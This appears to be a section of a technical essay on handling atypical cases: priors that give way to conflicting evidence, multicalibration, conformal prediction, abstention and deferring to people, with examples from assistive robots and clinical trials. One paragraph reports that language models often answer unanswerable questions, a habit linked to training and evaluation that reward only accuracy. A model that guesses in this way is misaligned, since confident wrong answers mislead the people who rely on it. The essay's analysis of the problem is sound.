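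Recent work on assistive arms tries to let the user catch the mistake. In *shared autonomy*, a person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot infers what they are reaching for and helps. If a tissue and a cup are in roughly the same direction, the arm's first movements look the same for both, so the user can't tell which one the robot has inferred until the arm has moved much of the way.

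In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a robot arm choose movements that make it obvious which object it has inferred the user wants. The robot compares how probable each possible movement would be if the user wanted that object with how probable it would be if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. It picks a movement that favours the inferred object and also makes progress toward it, so it might swing wide of a cup on its way to a tissue. The user can then relax and let the arm finish if the inference is right, or correct it early if it is wrong. In studies with 20 people using a simulation and 15 using a real arm, the method helped users understand what the robot had inferred and reduced their steering effort.

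The robot still infers the goal with the standard exp(β × value) formula, and its confidence affects how much control it takes. Below 60% confidence, the user keeps their normal share. Above that, the robot's share grows in proportion to its confidence and as the arm nears the object. In the earlier example, the robot with β fixed at 3 assigned a 99.8% probability to the phone, so close to the object it would take almost all of the extra control. The robot that allowed for β = 0 assigned 82% and would take about 55% of the extra control. A wrong β would therefore give a user with a tremor less control just when they needed to correct the arm. Liu and colleagues note that the robot could learn the formula's settings from demonstrations, which might reduce this problem if the demonstrations came from the person who will use the arm.

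The robot also takes over completely when the user lets go of the joystick. This is convenient if the user has seen that the arm is heading for the right object, but a user whose hand is tired or has been pulled away by a spasm would give the same signal. The robot chooses from a fixed list of objects, so however clearly it moves, it can't offer to do anything else, such as pushing the cup out of the way. Clear movement would at least let the user see the mistake sooner and steer against it.

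## How to set the strength of a prior against the evidence

Engineers often set the strength of a prior by trial, choosing the λ or β that works best on their tests. A setting that suits typical cases can still fail on atypical ones. Statisticians have more general methods, many of them developed for clinical trials. A similar problem arises there when a company tests a drug on children after large trials in adults. The adult results are useful prior information, but children may respond differently. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), adult results used at full strength would often overwhelm the children's results, whatever those were. But a trial that ignores the adult results needs to enroll more children.

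### Checking for conflict before combining

The simplest method is to check whether the prior could plausibly have produced the reading, by using the prior and the noise to calculate the probability of a reading at least that extreme. In the earlier example, the prior has mean 0 and spread 1, and the instrument's noise also has spread 1. The variances of the true values and the noise add, so readings should have a spread of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. A reading of 6 is 4.2 of these spreads from the mean, and readings at least that extreme should occur in about 2 of every 100,000 cases. The Gaussian rule alone would give an estimate of 3, with no warning that the reading was so improbable.

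This is a *prior predictive check*. George Box's *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a statistical model into a predictive part for criticising the model and a posterior part for making estimates. *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism* (Bailey and Box, 1980) recommends using the posterior only if the predictive check has not discredited the model.

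A surprising reading can mean that the prior or the description of the noise is wrong. Evans and Moshonov adapted Box's check to separate the two in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (2006). Suppose an instrument measures the same patient eight times. If the noise follows a bell curve of known spread, the average contains all the information in the readings about the true value, so only the average can conflict with the prior. The scatter around the average tests the noise description. Eight readings between 5 and 7 suggest an unusual patient, while eight between −20 and 30 suggest a broken instrument. Evans and Moshonov advise checking the noise description first, because a conflict with the prior means little if that description is wrong.

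The check also works for proportions. In one of their examples, the prior expects a success rate of around 20%. For nine successes in ten attempts, the check gives a probability of about 0.01%, a clear conflict with the prior. For one success in ten, it gives 74%.

A reading that is improbable under the prior doesn't prove that the case is atypical. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 people belong to a separate group whose true value is 6, and the rest follow the prior. Flagging readings of 6 or more in either direction would catch about 50 of the group and 2 other people. Lowering the threshold to 4.2, which is three predictive spreads, would catch 96 of the group and about 270 other people.

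Poor evidence can completely hide a conflict with the prior. With a noise spread of 5, a reading of 6 is only 1.2 predictive spreads from the mean, and typical cases produce readings at least that extreme 24% of the time. The check therefore can't make up for weak perception.

Finding a conflict between the prior and the data doesn't determine what to do next. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes one option, which is to prepare a series of progressively weaker priors in advance and move along it until the conflict disappears. Collecting more data also helps, unless the prior has ruled out the truth. For models too complicated to check with formulas, *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) discusses checks that need only simulated data.

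### Priors that give way to surprising evidence

A designer can also choose a prior that weakens automatically when the evidence contradicts it. A bell curve can't do this because its tails are too thin. According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), the tails determine how a conflict between prior and evidence is resolved, and a heavy-tailed prior has almost no influence once the conflict is large. The design goal in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* is for such a prior to give nearly the same results as a bell curve when there is no conflict.

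A *mixture prior* is an easy way to get heavy tails. Suppose a case has a 90% chance of coming from the usual curve, with spread 1, and a 10% chance of coming from a wide curve, with spread 10, and both curves have mean 0. A reading of 6 is about 950 times as probable under the wide curve as under the narrow one. The prior odds of the wide curve are 1 to 9, so its posterior odds are about 106 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The narrow curve alone gives an estimate of 3, and the wide curve alone gives 5.94. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the curves' posterior probabilities, is 5.9.

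| Reading | Bell-curve estimate | Mixture estimate | Spread of the mixture's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.86 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.65 | 1.26 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 5.91 | 1.03 |

The mixture barely changes the estimate for an ordinary reading of 1. Its posterior spread, unlike the bell curve's, depends on the reading and is largest around 4, where the case could plausibly be either typical or atypical.

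The drawback of the mixture is that it gives a faulty reading more weight. If the true value is 0 and a glitch produces the 6, the error is 5.9 with the mixture and 3 with the bell curve. The mixture still has a lower average squared error as long as fewer than about a quarter of readings of 6 are such glitches. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* puts the heavy tails on the prior because it assumes that the data can be trusted. Where instruments often fail, a designer might put the heavy tails on the noise instead, so that the system would treat the same reading as a fault. The choice depends on whether unusual people or faulty readings are more common, and a second measurement can often settle it.

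*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) explains that a weight of 0.2 on the wide curve corresponds to a 20% chance that the prior conflicts with the new data. For a condition that affects one person in 1,000, the corresponding weight would be 0.1%, and a reading of 6 would then give an estimate of 4.4. The correction was larger in the first section because the prior there included a group known to have a value of 6. The wide curve doesn't specify how unusual people differ, so it spreads its probability over many values and gives less to 6.

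This spreading can cause trouble if the second curve is too wide. In the 90–10 example, widening that curve from a spread of 10 to 10,000 would give each value so little probability that the narrow curve would keep 89% of the weight, and the estimate would fall back to 3.3. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that designers can avoid it by choosing the weight and the width together. In this example, a starting weight of about 99% on the very wide curve would bring the estimate back to about 6, but that weight would no longer represent the chance that a case is atypical.

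A narrower second curve can bias the estimate. Ratta and colleagues consider a trial that combines 50 new control patients with earlier data worth 100 patients. The second curve in their prior is worth only one patient, which is a common choice. When the earlier data conflict severely with the new data, the mixture drops the earlier data, but the second curve still pulls the estimate towards its own centre. As the conflict grows in the unfavourable direction, the chance of approving a useless drug approaches 100%.

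Other methods set the weight after the new data are collected. *WOW* (2025) describes one that uses a prior predictive check to set the weight of earlier data, and gives an example in which adaptive methods still weight those data too heavily. The FDA's draft calls such methods dynamic, and calls those that discount earlier data by a fixed amount static. It advises companies to simulate a wide range of conflicts between the earlier and new data before the trial begins.

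Some of the earlier repairs work similarly. The robots that inferred β mixed confident predictions with vaguer ones, and the prompts warning that pictures might be altered were meant to give the unusual more weight. Selective anchoring differs because it protects well-measured parts of a scan even when they are unsurprising.

### Learning the strength from data

When there are many cases or groups, the amount by which they differ can determine the strength of the prior. A *hierarchical model* takes noisy measurements from all of them and estimates two things together, the value for each group and the spread of true values across groups. The estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result, where

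weight on the group's own result = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + noise variance)

The FDA's draft mentions a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in which researchers estimated the effect in Asia, Europe, North America and the rest of the world, using a model that moved each region's estimate towards the overall effect. This makes estimates from regions with few patients less erratic.

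Suppose an instrument with noise variance 1 measures many people once each, and the readings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. The true values must then have a variance of about 1, so each person's estimate gives half the weight to their reading and half to the mean, and a reading of 6 gives an estimate of 3. If the readings had a variance of 10, the true values would have a variance of 9, and the estimate would be 5.4.

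A prior's learned strength mostly reflects the typical majority. If one person in 1,000 has a true value of 6, including these people raises the variance of the true values only from 1 to about 1.04, and the estimate for a reading of 6 rises only from 3 to 3.05. Adding atypical people to the data therefore barely helps if the model still describes everyone with a single bell curve.

Giving the atypical group its own average and standard deviation solves that problem, but estimating them requires data from enough members. If exact measurements of three members have a standard deviation of 2, a 95% confidence interval for the group's true standard deviation runs from about 1 to 12.6. For a new member measured with noise of standard deviation 1, the appropriate weight on the reading could then be anywhere from 52% to 99%. With 100 members and the same standard deviation, the range of weights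 narrows to 76–84%, but finding 100 people with a one-in-1,000 condition means examining about 100,000 people.

When the data don't determine a prior's strength, that strength depends on a second prior, which the designer places on the strength itself. The FDA warns in its draft that in this situation even a prior meant to contain almost no information can have a large effect, and can favour values already known to be unlikely.

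Hierarchical models also assume that nothing known beforehand distinguishes the groups. The FDA gives the example of a cancer drug that targets a molecule only some patients have, where this assumption fails. Doctors would expect the drug to affect patients with and without the molecule differently, so pulling the estimates for the two groups towards a shared average makes no sense until the model accounts for that difference. A known limb difference is a similar reason not to treat someone as a random draw from the general population.

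### Soft rules inside neural networks

Neural networks can learn how strictly to follow a built-in rule. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, studied symmetry rules, such as the rule that rotating a pendulum's starting position should rotate its predicted path by the same angle. A network that must follow this rule strictly can't represent any exception, so if a steady wind blows from one side, its predictions will be wrong however much data it receives.

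Their method replaces each layer of the network with the sum of two layers, A and B. Layer A must obey the rule, while B can do anything. Training then minimises

prediction error + ‖A‖² ÷ 2σ_A² + ‖B‖² ÷ 2σ_B²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared weights in A, and σ_A and σ_B set how cheaply each layer can grow. In the pendulum experiments, σ_A² was 100,000 and σ_B² was 1, so a weight of a given size cost 100,000 times as much in B as in A. The network therefore explains what it can with the rule and uses B only for what is left over.

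When the symmetry was exact, the combined network did about as well as the strict one. When wind made the symmetry inexact, the combined network did better than both the strict network and the one without a rule. When the wrong symmetry was built in, the strict network failed, but the combined network did as well as the one without a rule. The exact penalties mattered little as long as the penalty on A was small.

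They also tested a soft version of the convolutional rule, which suits photographs but has no basis in ordinary tables of numbers.

| | No rule | Soft rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (error rate) | 37.6% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Energy data (squared error) | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Wine data (squared error) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The soft rule kept nearly all the benefit of the strict rule on photographs. It seems to have done less damage than the strict rule on the other data, though the energy results varied by almost 0.5 between runs. The method doesn't always help. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the combined network predicted less accurately than a network without any rule, and training on a humanoid robot became unstable.

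A soft rule makes a hypothesis improbable instead of excluding it. But the network may still fail to learn exceptions for people with unusual bodies, because the penalty can outweigh the improvement in prediction. The wind affected every example in the pendulum data, whereas a sixth finger affects about one hand in 1,000. Suppose that representing a sixth finger adds 50 units to the penalty on B and reduces the prediction error by 5 units for each six-fingered hand in the training data. With three such hands, the full correction reduces the error by only 15 units, which is less than the added penalty. With twenty, it reduces the error by 100 units, which clearly justifies the penalty.

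### Multicalibration

A system that answers "five fingers" for every hand, with 99.9% confidence, is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong about every six-fingered person.

*Multicalibration* requires a system to be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea and a way to achieve it. The method takes a trained system, labelled examples and a collection of rules that define groups. It looks for a group and a confidence level at which the stated probabilities are wrong by more than a chosen tolerance, shifts them towards the observed rate, and repeats until it finds no more such errors. The corrected system is close to calibrated for every sufficiently large group in the collection, and its overall accuracy is no worse than before.

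In the first section's example, 2,098 of 100,000 hands had a blur like a sixth finger, and 100 of those hands really had six. Suppose the hands with such a blur form one of the groups. Only 95.2% of this group have five fingers, so the method lowers the system's confidence from 99.9% to 95.2%. The system still wrongly answers "five" for all 100 six-fingered hands, though its confidence is now closer to what it should be. If the photographs were sharp enough that most hands in the group had six fingers, the correction would change the answer to "six".

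The rules must use only information available before the system answers. They can't refer to "people with six fingers", because the system has to find out the number of fingers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns an 80% chance of rain to each of ten days in a rainy city. If it rains on eight of them, the forecast was accurate, even though it was pessimistic about the two sunny days, which nobody could have identified in advance.

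The guarantee covers only groups above a minimum share of the population. A simple upper bound on the number of labelled examples needed grows with the sixth power of one divided by that share, so halving the share multiplies the bound by 64. The researchers improve on this bound, but smaller groups still need more data.

Some measures of multicalibration can also hide a complete failure on a small group, because they multiply each group's error by its share of the population. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population and the system's probabilities for it are wrong by 100 percentage points, the measured error is only 0.1 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) notes this problem and also reports the worst group's error without multiplying by its share. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) deliberately gives more weight to large groups, on the grounds that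 users usually fix the biggest problems first.

Listing every group in advance quickly becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no traits give more than a million combinations. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that existing fairness guarantees cover only the groups that someone specified or a search flagged.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, describes a method that doesn't need a list of groups in advance. It takes relevant features, such as age and country, and uses decision trees to find the groups where the system's confidence is wrong. On 11 public datasets, the method reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the best alternative. It also improved on the existing calibration in 24 of 27 models that Meta was running. For groups specified in advance, its advantage over the best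 alternative was much smaller, 54% to 51%.

The safeguards that keep MCGrad from reacting to chance also keep it from correcting rare confident errors. By default, it can't treat a group separately unless the group has at least 160 training examples. The sum of p(1 − p) over the group must also be at least 20, where p is the probability the system currently gives. Meeting this second requirement takes 80 examples when p is 50% but about 20,000 when p is 99.9%, so the system can need far more examples to correct a confident mistake.

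Multicalibration can also use up data that would be more useful elsewhere. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, in earlier tests, ordinary calibration gave better results within groups on some tasks than setting aside part of the data for multicalibration.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It works with any trained system and uses labelled examples that weren't used to train it. For each example, it scores how badly the true answer fits the system's prediction. It then sets a threshold high enough to include, say, 99% of these true answers. For each new case, it returns every answer that scores below the threshold. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the set contains the truth at least 99% of the time on average.

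For finger counts, a set containing only "five" meets that target because it is right 99.9% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that sets can meet the target on average but still miss the truth too often for some groups. It also proves that some stronger guarantees, covering narrower and narrower kinds of case, are impossible without further assumptions.

Group-conditional conformal prediction sets a separate threshold for each group, so the guarantee holds within each group. If a person belongs to several groups, the method in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the highest of those groups' thresholds. The groups can also depend on the true answer, which multicalibration doesn't allow. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) covers groups defined by the input, the true answer or both.

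This allows a guarantee for six-fingered hands. If the method must include the true finger count for 99% of five-fingered hands and 99% of six-fingered hands, it has to return "five or six" for all 2,098 blurred hands. The 100 six-fingered people no longer get a confidently wrong answer, but the 1,998 five-fingered people get a less useful one.

In a very small group, the guarantee holds but is of little use. With a target of 99%, a separate threshold needs at least 99 labelled members of the group. With fewer, the method can meet the target only by including every possible answer. Methods that fit overlapping groups together can instead weaken the guarantee. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the possible shortfall by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. With a million labelled cases and ten groups,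 the bound is about 9 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, but over 100 points for one that makes up 0.1%, so it guarantees nothing for the smaller group. The paper later gives a tighter bound.

Both methods miss groups that nobody has recorded. A liveness check can't have a separate threshold for people who can't blink if the calibration data don't identify them. MCGrad doesn't need the groups to be named, but it needs features that distinguish their members. Recording a disability or facial difference would make it possible to apply both methods, though some people will have good reasons not to disclose it.

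### Abstention and referral to a person

A system can also pass a case to a person when it is unsure. It usually does this by calculating uncertainty from the model's output probabilities and abstaining when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If it referred every hand for which its confidence was below 96%, people would review the 2,098 blurred hands and might find the 100 with six fingers.

A system that abstains when its confidence is low will still give wrong answers when its confidence is high. Suppose it handles 1,000 typical cases, getting 900 right with high confidence and 100 wrong with low confidence, and 10 atypical cases, getting 8 wrong with high confidence and 2 right with low confidence. Abstaining raises its accuracy on the typical cases it answers from 90% to 100%, but lowers its accuracy on the atypical ones it answers from 20% to zero.

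*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. According to *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the gap before abstention is a good indicator of the gap afterwards, which is a reason to reduce the original gap first. Under-represented groups can also be the ones a model is least certain about. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), abstention then leaves their members without the help that everyone else gets from the system.

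Language models often answer when they shouldn't. *EARS* (2026) summarises AbstentionBench, a collection of tests in which even strong reasoning models often gave answers to unanswerable questions. *Twin Worlds* (2026) attributes this tendency partly to training aimed at high benchmark scores. An April 2026 article in *Nature*, cited in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), links hallucination to evaluations that reward only accuracy. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score.

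A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. If it is 95.2% confident that a blurred hand has five fingers, it should still answer "five" unless a mistake would lose about 20 points or more. The penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A surgeon who believes that a patient's anatomy is 95% likely to be normal can still order another scan without weakening that prior, because missing an abnormality would be much worse than doing an unnecessary scan.

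*Learning to defer* trains a system to decide which cases to hand to a person, based on where the model and the person each tend to be right. Whether handing over a case helps depends on who receives it. In one experiment in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the expert specialised in dogs. On photographs of other things, the expert was right 38.3% of the time and the model 67.1%. Under one method, combined accuracy on these photographs fell to 63.1% when the system sent 25% of them to the expert, and to 43.3% when it sent 90%.

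Results with real medical images are recent and mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) used chest X-rays to test a system that could show the doctor the model's findings when it handed over a case. The system's accuracy was above the 92.3% baseline, while a standard learning-to-defer method did worse. Showing the doctor the model's findings could also pass on the model's prior.

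*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a system that sends skin images either to clinicians or to one of two models, each trained for a different group of patients. At one setting, it sent about half of the images to the models, and about 30% of those went to the model for the group the patient did not belong to. This did limited harm because each model also worked adequately on the other group.

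Referring an atypical case to a person helps only if that person is less misled by the same expectations. The medical students did much better than the models on the atypical images in AdversarialAnatomyBench, so sending those images to them would have helped. But the pedestrians who turned Adam's wheelchair around would have made the same mistake as the machine.
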